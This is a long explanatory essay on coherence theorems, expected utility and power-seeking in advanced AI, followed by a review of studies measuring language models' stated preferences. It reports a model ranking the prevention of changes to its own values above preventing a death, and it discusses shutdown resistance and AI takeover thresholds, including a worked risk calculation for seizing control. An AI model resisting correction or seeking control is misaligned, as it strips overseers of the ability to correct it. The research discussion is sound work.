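The three pizzas, the Monday shirts and the certain £30 all involve outcomes that come up more than once. Ngo argues that, strictly speaking, this never happens. A traveller who returns to San Francisco is a little older and has new memories, so we can never observe her choosing inconsistently between the same states, even if we insist that she cares about states and not histories.

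With people, we usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind, although the second offer leads to a slightly different state in which they also remember refusing. But ignoring memories can be a mistake. An agent might leave a good place to find out what a bad one is like, and then come back. If we leave memories out of the state, the trip looks like a pointless loop, even though what the agent learned may be valuable.

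Ngo concludes that a claim about coherent behaviour has content only if we sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important. He would rather drop formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour and ask how goal-directed a system is, because this is clearly partly a matter of judgement. In a later note, he wrote that he had lost confidence in his exact definitions but stood by the main argument.

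Wentworth replied to Shah that the argument from histories is weaker if we know how a system would behave in every possible situation, which we can often find out for an AI. Shah agreed that expected utility theory then has content. But a complete policy is not enough, since the utility function that gives 1 to every history that fits the policy is itself built from a complete policy. The theory regains content when we see how the agent chooses between the same outcomes given different alternatives or different odds. For instance, if the woman in the last example says she cares only about money, her two choices are enough to show that she violates independence. Shah also asked how anyone could have such a record of behavior when arguing in general terms about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

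Wentworth's other answer is to look for a resource that the agent values only as a means to other things. Money works well because more of it is better, all else equal, and amounts of it add up. If an agent spends money to get from Y to X, we infer that it prefers X to Y. Suppose someone pays $1 each for three changes of pizza topping and ends up with the topping they started with. Then either no utility function over toppings describes them, or they don't always prefer more money with the same topping. We could still describe them as maximizing a utility function over their history of changes, but not one over toppings that we can measure with money.

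Wentworth calls the resource a measuring stick of utility, and thinks it can make coherence theorems useful well beyond markets. For example, a foraging bacterium has limited energy, so a theorem about efficient energy use could yield falsifiable predictions about it. Each extra unit of the resource need not be equally valuable, since a person can always prefer more money while caring less about each extra dollar.

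Finding the measuring stick without already knowing what the agent wants is difficult. Wentworth asked what program could identify the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. A reader added that a resource held by an enemy makes an agent worse off, so we may need to count only the resources the agent controls. To do that, we would first have to find the agent. Wentworth considered the problem unsolved, but argued that energy and money are useful for so many goals that any system with a large effect on the world will probably want them.

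Shah accepts that coherence theorems yield real predictions once we assume that a system has no preferences about how it uses its resources but does have preferences about what it can get with them. The disagreement is about where these assumptions come from. They are often obvious for a bacterium or a company, but for advanced AI in general they are part of what the coherence argument is meant to establish.

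### Whether a policy describes an agent better

If preferences are so hard to pin down, it might be better to describe an agent only by its policy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three further reasons to doubt that a utility function describes a person or an AI system well. The paper's own proposals don't rely on policies alone, but its objections help test what a policy can replace.

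They object that people often can't measure values on a single scale. In one example, someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have a preferential gap between the two, which no utility function can represent.

A policy avoids this, because it can specify that she stays without implying that staying is better. But the same policy fits both someone who prefers democracy and someone who can't compare the two countries. They might respond differently if the richer country offered slightly higher wages to one and an election to the other, and a policy for the original choice doesn't specify how. An AI assistant that treated her decision as a settled preference might steer her away from jobs abroad. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to represent gaps in people's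 preferences partly to prevent this.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the same idea to assistants that handle many kinds of request. If an assistant gets 9 units of reward for an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and tries to maximize its total, it has a reason to persuade its user to ask for easier things. They suggest giving it complete preferences between outcomes in which the user makes the same requests at the same times, but none between outcomes in which the requests differ. This extends Thornley's proposal for shutdown, replacing the shutdown time with a change of request. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

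Developers could instead give the assistant a policy of never influencing what its user asks for. They would have to specify what counts as influence in each situation, including ones they hadn't thought of. A preferential gap would cover those situations automatically, because the assistant would have nothing to gain from influencing the user. This is one advantage of describing the assistant by its preferences rather than by a list of permitted actions.

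Another objection is that maximizing expected utility can take too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that agents can quickly find choices that satisfy the axioms for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for a large class of others. Agents with utility functions in that class have to settle for an approximation, or satisfy the axioms but give up on doing well by their original utility function. Some utility functions are hard even to evaluate. In one example, someone values a road network more if a round trip through every town costs less than a certain amount. With 20 towns, there are about 60 million billion round trips, and no known shortcut works well for every map.

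Following a policy can take much less computation. A driver who always goes to the nearest town not yet visited needs to compare only 190 distances to plan a route through 20 towns. The route may be longer than necessary, and the driver's policy is dominated if finding a shorter one would take less effort than it saves. A theory that counts every possible policy as available ignores the effort of searching. Describing the driver by a policy doesn't remove that effort either, since someone still has to find a good policy. But a developer can do the search once, during training, and the finished system can then use the result many times.

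How well this works depends on the form of the policy. The rule about the nearest town also works on a new map, but a memorized route, even a perfect one, fails if a road on it closes.

The third objection is that we learn very little about what an agent wants from knowing that it is consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We might infer that this person likes apples more than oranges, but a utility function that assigns 1 to this exact series of purchases and 0 to every other fits the evidence equally well. The shopper can use expected utility theory to work out how to get what they want, but not to decide what to want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even for advanced AI, we need further assumptions about its utility function before we can predict much of what it will do.

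Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a list of someone's comparisons between histories would be enormous and give little or no guidance in a new situation. A bare policy, which is just a list of actions, has the same problem in a more serious form. If the list covers every possible situation, it contains the answer for the new one, but an observer who has seen only part of it can't work out the rest. Preferences about a few broad features, such as cost and comfort, allow a prediction because we assume that the agent cares about the same features in new cases. That assumption can be wrong, and the axioms don't guarantee it.

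Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences, too, are only part of the explanation, because people construct them from reasons and values. For example, to judge whether an action is helpful, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do. Suppose an assistant has booked the cheapest train for its user 50 times, and then a cheaper but slower coach service opens. Its past bookings fit both a policy of booking the cheapest transport and a policy of booking the cheapest train. If we know it chose those trains because its user was short of money and had plenty of time, we can predict it will book the coach.

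## From coherence to predictions about advanced AI

Even if rationality requires one of the axioms, or an agent that violates it can lose money, we still don't know what any particular machine will do. Something has to make the machine satisfy the axiom, and even then we need to know something about its goals to predict whether it will resist shutdown or gather resources. Bales examines three premises that would link the axioms to predictions about AI: that violating any of the four axioms makes an agent exploitable, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He rejects all three as stated, but thinks weaker versions may be true.

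### An axiom without a money pump

Bales objects to the first premise because nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers £20 to £10 but would never give up a guaranteed £10 for a gamble on £20 that carried any risk of a broken leg, however small. If it already had such a gamble, it would pay a penny to remove the risk, whether the risk was one in ten or one in a billion. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, because it gets a little safety for its penny.

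He also doubts that advanced AI must avoid quasi-exploitation. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could offer this system infinite value for £100. But the system would have to consider whether it had a better way to pursue infinite value with £100 than paying a probable liar, and it probably would.

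The coherence argument could do without continuity. Mathematicians have developed models of rational agents that drop it, some of which also drop completeness, but these models rule out less behaviour and so may predict less. Bales also takes seriously the option of keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model AI, but he doesn't defend this view in detail.

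### Whether it pays to be unexploitable

The case for the second premise is that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will all tend to make AI more competent. Bales accepts that this will make AI less exploitable than it would otherwise be, but he doubts that it will remove every weakness, because some may not be worth removing.

Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, as Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Different majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep majority voting because the cycles do little harm or because voting has other advantages. The comparison with AI is imperfect because one of those advantages is settling disputes between people, which a single AI system may not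 need to do.

To exploit an AI's preferences, someone would have to know them and control the goods involved. Bales gives the example of an AI with exploitable preferences about a rare mineral, which someone who has none of the mineral can't exploit. People could also take advantage of an AI by lying to it, threatening it, or using better knowledge of the stock market to trade against it, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect it from any of these. Bales allows that the danger of exploitation might be greater if an adversary could read the AI's source code.

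Making an AI satisfy the axioms also has drawbacks. It takes effort that could go into something else, such as making the AI better at finance, and calculating expected utilities exactly can take an impractical amount of computation. A less obvious drawback arises when one AI designs another. Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give its successor transitive preferences, it has to change one of these. Suppose it makes the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to replace C with A, which the designer considers paying to make things worse. An AI with circular preferences may therefore have a reason not to give its successor consistent ones, contrary to Omohundro's expectation that self-improving systems would remove such flaws. The example assumes that the designer cares about what happens regardless of which system causes it.

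Bales still thinks that efforts to make AI more competent should tend to push it towards behaving as if it maximizes expected utility, especially in situations that it is likely to encounter and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

### Incoherence that optimization leaves behind

Yudkowsky's version of the claim was already weaker than the premise Bales rejects. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that if an inconsistency is simple enough for people to predict and harmful enough to matter, a highly capable agent would have the resources to find and remove it. Subtler inconsistencies might remain. For example, an agent might give a mathematical claim a low probability, and later give a higher probability to the claim together with a lemma that helps to prove it. This breaks the laws of probability, because the claim and the lemma together can't be more likely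 than the claim alone.

Arbital also lists possible exceptions. Some inconsistencies might not leave an agent worse off. Developers might build a powerful system by running a fixed algorithm on an enormous amount of hardware, and prevent the system from modifying itself. Arbital advises against any safety method that would fail catastrophically if advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

Wei Dai later described three ways in which optimized agents might fail to appear coherent. An agent may behave incoherently in situations very unlike those in its training, because no training process can cover everything. Developers may accept some incoherence to save computing power, which Eric Drexler had suggested limiting for safety. They may also want incoherence, as in Peter Eckersley's proposal that an AI unsure which moral theory is correct should pick one at random for each decision, as people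 arguably do.

Dai thought that each of these might turn out to be temporary. An agent trained on a wide enough range of situations could come to explicitly maximize expected utility and keep doing so in new situations, where its utility function might be very hard to predict. As computing gets cheaper, a developer who stops economizing on it gains an advantage over those who still do. In Eckersley's design, if one moral theory happened to control a decision, that decision could be to rewrite the whole system in the theory's favour.

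### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known case that the coherence argument still supports a prediction in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Shah's example of a twitching robot shows that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace replies that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find such a function. We also have to know what is going on inside the agent. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. They are behaving the same way now, but we expect the second couple to settle their dispute eventually and drive off.

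In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that restricts the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function fits these purchases, but if the assistant only wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change.

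The pressure toward coherence could act in three ways: an agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a reference page also by Grace, lists roughly what has to be true for an agent to reform itself.

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if this depends on how all its preferences fit together.
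- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent. It might instead conclude that losing the money is fine, because each exchange was good.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

Grace argues that an agent that meets these conditions will usually become more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. Suppose the value it puts on a red ball varies between ten and fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring one exact sequence of purchases, so it will want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Grace compares an inconsistent agent to a company that rotates three chief executives with different plans, each of whom spends time undoing the last one's work.

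None of this shows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still have the Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. An AI might meet the conditions more easily than a person, since software is easier to inspect and alter than a brain, but intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a system meets them.

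### Whether the pressure acts on preferences or policies

The gym assistant's policy loses its user's money. Grace says that this gives the assistant a reason to change its overall policy, and that if the policy comes from something like preferences, the natural change is to make those preferences more coherent. But the assistant could also keep its inconsistent preferences and check each new deal against the ones it has turned down or given up. It would then refuse the $6 evening membership, because it could have kept the better membership for $5. This is Thornley's policy for agents with preferential gaps, and it saves the same dollar as making the preferences coherent would.

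Training doesn't clearly favour one repair over the other. Developers score a system's behaviour in a sample of situations and adjust the system to score higher. If all three gym offers come in one training episode and the score depends on the final membership and its price, both repairs earn the same score. If the offers come in separate episodes, or a rater approves each step on its own, the score may not reflect the loss. If no episode includes anything like these offers, the assistant can stay exploitable without losing any reward.

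A stronger argument for coherence applies to the situations that developers do sample. Dai cites the AI researcher Jessica Taylor's point that in situations similar to its training, a trained policy should act like a rational agent maximizing its expected score, because a policy that did so would have scored higher. This argument doesn't depend on money pumps, since the score is already a number and training favours a higher average. But it only concerns coherence in maximizing the score, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that a system trained to maximize a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially when it moves to a different environment.

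Training therefore acts directly on policies and only indirectly on preferences. If a system relies on the same stored evaluation of gyms and money in many situations, correcting that evaluation in one situation will improve its choices in the others, including some untested ones. If it has learned a separate habit for each situation, the correction may not change its behavior outside the training examples.

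*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that some developers increasingly train language models directly for coherence. It predicts that the pressure for coherence will grow when many AI systems work together, because each must be predictable enough for the others to plan around. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses losses from Dutch books as a training objective, so a model can be penalized for inconsistent probabilities even if no one exploits them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes similar checks for choices as well as beliefs, but describes coherence as largely neutral about values and no substitute for other ways of judging what a model does.

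### When the reward favours a constraint

Training reinforces rewarded behaviour, and developers may be able to reward behaviour that violates an axiom. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that an AI could keep absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing, without facing any pressure to give them up. The AI would score each act by how seriously it expects the act to violate its duties, round the scores, and compare acts by the rounded scores, breaking ties by expected value. Rounding lets it take very small risks, such as the risk of killing someone while driving to a supermarket.

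In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill her, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, firing will only frighten her. If a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, Ronnie should fire, because he might save many lives. But if he knew that the loaded chamber was next, his duty would forbid him to fire, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. Together, these verdicts violate the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to independence.

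Ronnie would therefore avoid free information. He currently prefers to fire, but if he looked at the chamber before deciding, then whatever he saw, he would not fire. He might even pay a little to stay ignorant. Barrington's general reply to arguments from avoidable loss is that an absolutist doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes, so an act with a worse outcome need not be a mistake.

Barrington describes two ways to train such a system. Developers could punish it for taking an unacceptable risk even when things turn out well, for example when it prescribes a headache drug with a 50% chance of killing the patient and the patient recovers. Alternatively, they could train one part of the system to maximize reward and another to veto acts that are too risky, so that the first part learns not to suggest them. With either method, the system would gain nothing in training by dropping its prohibitions.

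This is a good reply to the claim that training must push AI towards maximizing the value of outcomes. But a system that learns from the punishments may still maximize expected utility if we count taking a forbidden risk as part of the outcome, just as we counted the disappointment of missing a guaranteed £30. Barrington's reply also doesn't address whether competition or self-modification could erode the prohibitions after training.

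### From maximization to goals

Bales rejects his third premise, about prediction, for the same reason as Shah. He adds that restricting the utility function isn't enough if the agent can assign any probabilities. For example, someone who only wants to stay dry will leave their umbrella at home if they are certain it won't rain. So to predict what an AI will do, we need to know something about both its goals and its beliefs.

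Bales suggests that we might learn about an AI's likely goals by studying current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of chess games it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many. It would probably benefit from surviving and having more resources, because both would help it win more games. But once we know this much about its goals, the formal theory may add little. Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI together, including informal ones about goals and how agents pursue them.

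Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about power-seeking, tried to make a prediction from less information. In his example, a robot can go left, which leads to outcome A, or go right and then choose between B and C. If its preferences satisfy the four axioms and rank the three outcomes without ties, swapping the labels A, B and C in every possible way gives six sets of preferences. B or C comes first in four of the six, so most favour going right, which keeps more outcomes open. Turner showed that, where the power-seeking theorems apply, most coherent preferences favour keeping options open in this sense, just as most utility functions do. An agent's coherence is therefore some evidence that it will try to stay alive and keep its options open.

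The result disappears if preferences are about whole histories of actions and observations. Suppose the robot presses one of two buttons after going left or right, and on the left the buttons do nothing. Each button still produces a different history, so there are two possible histories on each side. Exactly half of the relabelled preferences now favour going left. Turner concludes that we can't infer anything about what an agent will do from its coherence over histories.

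Even in the favourable settings, "most" means most of the relabelled preferences. Developers don't choose an AI's preferences by shuffling labels, and a robot they have successfully trained to want A will go left. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines Turner and colleagues' theorems and an informal argument from misalignment, and concludes that neither shows a strong enough tendency to seek power to support the case for existential risk.

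### Power as a larger set of possibilities

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives a more general analysis. The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern an agent that moves endlessly among a finite set of states and collects rewards. Tarsney considers any finite decision tree in which the agent cares about the final outcome. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, although he doubts that coherence arguments justify this. He represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by treating its utility function as random, with no outcome favoured in advance, no utility function ruled out, and no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally.

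Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines this precisely in four ways and proves what the definitions imply for an agent with random goals that must choose between two situations, X and Y.

| How X gives more power than Y | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery Y offers, and more | X more often than Y |
| X extends the range of lotteries in every direction | X, with probability 1 |
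| X offers every lottery Y offers, and more, once Y's outcomes are relabelled | X at least as often as Y |
| X extends the range in every direction, once Y's outcomes are relabelled | X more often than Y |

Staying alive roughly fits the first row, if an agent that survives and does nothing can bring about the same lottery as one that is destroyed. Gathering free information does too, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money or energy might fit the second row if they help the agent with whatever it tries to do. In that case, the agent would accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome to get them.

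Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so they may fit none of the rows. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. If the agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1, the first option is worth 1 and the second 5/6. If it gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, the first is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent will choose unless we know more about its goals.

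The prediction is stronger if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, absolute power is at least as good as any other situation, whatever the agent's goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. But if future AI systems live among many rivals, as powerful people do now, pursuing power will be risky and will close off other options. Tarsney thinks we may then learn little from his results.

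He also leaves open how an aversion to seeking power would change the results, and whether one agent's power must come at the expense of others. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would accept anything the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Most importantly, he doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Agents made of parts

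All these analyses start with a single agent that has one set of goals. In 2025 Richard Ngo proposed instead to model an agent as a group of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and that may themselves be made of smaller agents. He calls this a scale-free theory because he wants it to apply equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. He thinks expected utility theory works well for one-off decisions among fixed options, but poorly for agents whose concepts change as they learn, or who rely on habits they found by trial and error.

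Ngo illustrates the problem with two agents that each want as much cake as possible and value every extra cake equally. If they merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it will either give all the cake to one of them or not care who gets it. They could toss a coin for control, but the loser would have a reason to break the agreement. They might do better with a procedure that each has a reason to follow honestly, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose.

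Ngo also considers having the parts agree on a complete policy. They could choose one that can't be improved for one part without harming another, but it wouldn't guide them in situations they hadn't foreseen. A procedure can handle new situations, and he suggests that the parts of a mind might settle their beliefs through something like a prediction market, choose actions by auction, and decide on values by voting.

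One commenter objected that agents who value every cake equally should accept all the cake going to whichever is easier to supply, since each would get more on average. Ngo replied that each would then exaggerate how hard it was to supply, and that an agent that learned it would get nothing would have a reason to back out. Another commenter argued that two merging AI systems would want a result that couldn't be improved for both, and that the mergers that achieve this produce an agent that maximizes expected utility. This argument is strongest if the two systems know each other's utilities and can make binding agreements, but Ngo's model is meant for agents that can't rely on either.

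Ngo's proposal is tentative, and so far offers a way of thinking about internal conflict more than a set of predictions. But it gives a reason why greater intelligence might not lead to a single simple goal. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, he considered the argument that AI goals will become increasingly systematic until they converge on maximizing something trivial. He answered that humans might prevent this, and that AI systems might too, because an agent usually serves its present goals best by keeping them.

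### Which predictions need the axioms

Some of the most worrying predictions depend on very little of expected utility theory. Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to resist shutdown even if its preferences violated independence or continuity. Completeness matters more for shutdown, because Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on preferential gaps, which completeness rules out.

Tarsney's strongest result also holds under weaker assumptions than the ones he makes. If X extends the range of lotteries in every direction, then for any lottery the agent might choose in Y, X offers one that is the same except that a little probability is moved from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. An agent that considers the new lottery better, and can carry out its plans, has a reason to choose X even if it has preferential gaps or violates independence in the way Buchak allows.

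It is less certain that an agent will want more options when they aren't better in every way. The ticket holder with the Allais preferences would pay $1,000 to remove an option she expected to take later, and Ronnie would rather not know which chamber is next. An agent that satisfies independence has no reason to do either in an ordinary decision tree. The ticket holder has no reason to either if she can rely on herself to carry out her original plan.

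The full theory matters most for predicting how much risk an AI will take. Suppose an AI gives its present position a utility of 0.6, success in taking control a utility of 1, and failure a utility of 0. If it maximizes expected utility, it will try to take control whenever its chance of success is above 60%. If it follows Buchak's squaring rule, it will try only when the square of that chance is above 0.6, which means a chance above about 77%. Under either rule, it would try if it were certain to succeed.

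## What measurements of AI systems show

A trained language model is a policy, meaning that it maps each context (all the text it has received so far) to probabilities for what it outputs next. Most tests of coherence examine a model's stated preferences rather than its policy as a whole. Researchers ask the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fit a utility function to its answers. Fewer studies have tried to test whether the policy is coherent, which is a separate question.

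### Fitting a utility function to choices

Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the usual method allows for noise. In a Thurstonian model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

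where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a kayak, a parrot and $10 have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The kayak then beats the parrot 84% of the time, the parrot beats the $10 equally often, and the kayak beats the $10 98% of the time. If a language model usually chose the $10 over the kayak but otherwise behaved like this, no averages would fit its choices well. Researchers can check a fit by using it to predict choices they left out.

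A good fit means that one noisy ranking summarizes the answers to this kind of question. The fit is informative only because the same utilities have to work for many pairs. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a language model must answer with a single token, such as one letter, its selection rule is exactly a standard random utility model from economics. Some utilities therefore always fit the choices from any one menu, just as any policy fits some utility function. The description is informative only if the utilities stay the same when the menu changes. The study tested its method by training an open model to have two known levels of risk aversion and recovered both from its choices on new menus.

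### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known study of this kind, *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers presented the options in both orders and combined the answers.

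Larger models had more coherent stated preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a preference cycle. Fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Simple statistical models could estimate the fitted utilities from the language models' internal activity.

Mazeika and colleagues tested expected utility with lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100. The difference between the utility they fitted to each lottery and the average utility of its outcomes shrank as models grew. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't directly test independence. The fitted utilities come from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, while von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from which gambles it accepts. The two scales can differ even for an agent that satisfies all four axioms. A direct test would use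 pairs of choices like Allais's.

Another experiment used 20 scenarios in which a starting state, such as working hard, led to a good or bad ending with some probability. Larger models' utilities for the starting states were closer to what we would expect if the models valued those states for their likely endings. The fit became much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. The fit under realistic probabilities is the kind of agreement between earlier and later values that Wentworth looked for in his examples of stored values.

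In the experiment closest to a test of behaviour, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these answers are still statements about imaginary situations.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive each model was and treated greater decisiveness as a sign of emerging completeness. But an indifferent agent can have complete preferences without being decisive, and an agent with a preferential gap can be decisive if it always breaks the tie the same way. A model that always picked the option listed first would look indifferent once the researchers combined the results from both orders. Detecting a gap would require slightly improving one option and checking whether the model still lacks a preference.

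Models also tend to give definite answers when the answer is undetermined. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that left some comparisons open. On one task, two models almost never recognized that a comparison was open, although they answered every matching question that the preferences did settle. This shows that a model's confident choice of one option is poor evidence that its preferences are complete. The researchers supplied the preferences, so the results aren't evidence about the models' own preferences or the coherence of their policies.

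### One ranking or several

A Thurstonian fit treats any remaining inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. If that assumption holds, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models by asking which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The models' choices were more inconsistent than noise around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

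Measurements suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Its combined choices can then form a cycle, as a board's majority votes can. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed depended on both the model and the subject. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough to describe its choices on the moral dilemmas, but it took about three to describe its choices on the jokes.

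This resembles the agent that draws a new complete ranking at the start of each problem, which is hard to distinguish from an agent with preferential gaps. But the violations also appeared in questions about cities and isotopes, which have correct answers, so some of the rankings may reflect different ways of guessing rather than different values.

The result is compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* because it comes from a stricter test. A model that picked A over C only 65% of the time in the example above would fail that test even though its preferences contained no cycle. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) also used formal tests that allow for noise. It tested choices between gambles and found that, among Llama models, violations were most common in the small Llama 3 8B Instruct. All of these experiments test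 stated preferences.

### The same question in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how they presented the questions. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the option labels or placed the questions after long software logs.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The overall order of the 50 outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another typically varied by a factor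 of about 2.5.

Some of the changes involved outcomes that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to its own values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. In a separate experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries by qualities such as how interesting their culture is. Changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question.

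Whether this makes a model's policy incoherent depends on whether its choices draw on the same budget. Robert's inconsistent prices for a life wasted money because all his purchases came out of one hospital budget. A model whose price for a life doubled between a news article and a Reddit post would also waste money if both documents determined spending from the same budget. If the model is only writing what it expects each audience to want, both answers may belong to a sensible policy. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks its user expects.

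Other changes are harder to justify. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models were 36% more likely to choose a premium product when paying with a gift card instead of a current account. The money buys the same goods either way, though people do similar things. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices with different time horizons and found that reordering the options could change the answer. For Claude models, this effect was strongest at horizons of 20 to 50 years, so stable answers at one horizon don't establish stability at another.

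Training a model to be more consistent may not improve it in other respects. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model had scored itself. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on difficult dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But the model also accepted its user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%.

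### Whether stated preferences guide action

If a fitted utility function describes a model's policy, it should predict what the model does when nobody asks for a preference. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of new pairwise choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one it ranked highly and sometimes one it ranked low.

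A panel of other language models, which didn't know the outcomes at stake, compared the results. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But simply urging a model to do well produced work that won 76.8% of the time.

An agent that maximizes expected utility wouldn't necessarily work harder for its favourite cause. If two causes are both better than nothing and effort has no downside, it should do its best for either. But a few words of encouragement improved these models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. They may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Doubt can't be the whole explanation, since in a similar competition, work whose success was tied to a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached.

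A model's values can affect its actions even if its fitted utilities poorly predict when this will happen. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persist with a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

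*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, and used these estimates to predict the last round of several games. The predictions were wrong, most consistently about the model's own payoff. A failure to plan ahead couldn't explain these errors, because no decisions came after the last round.

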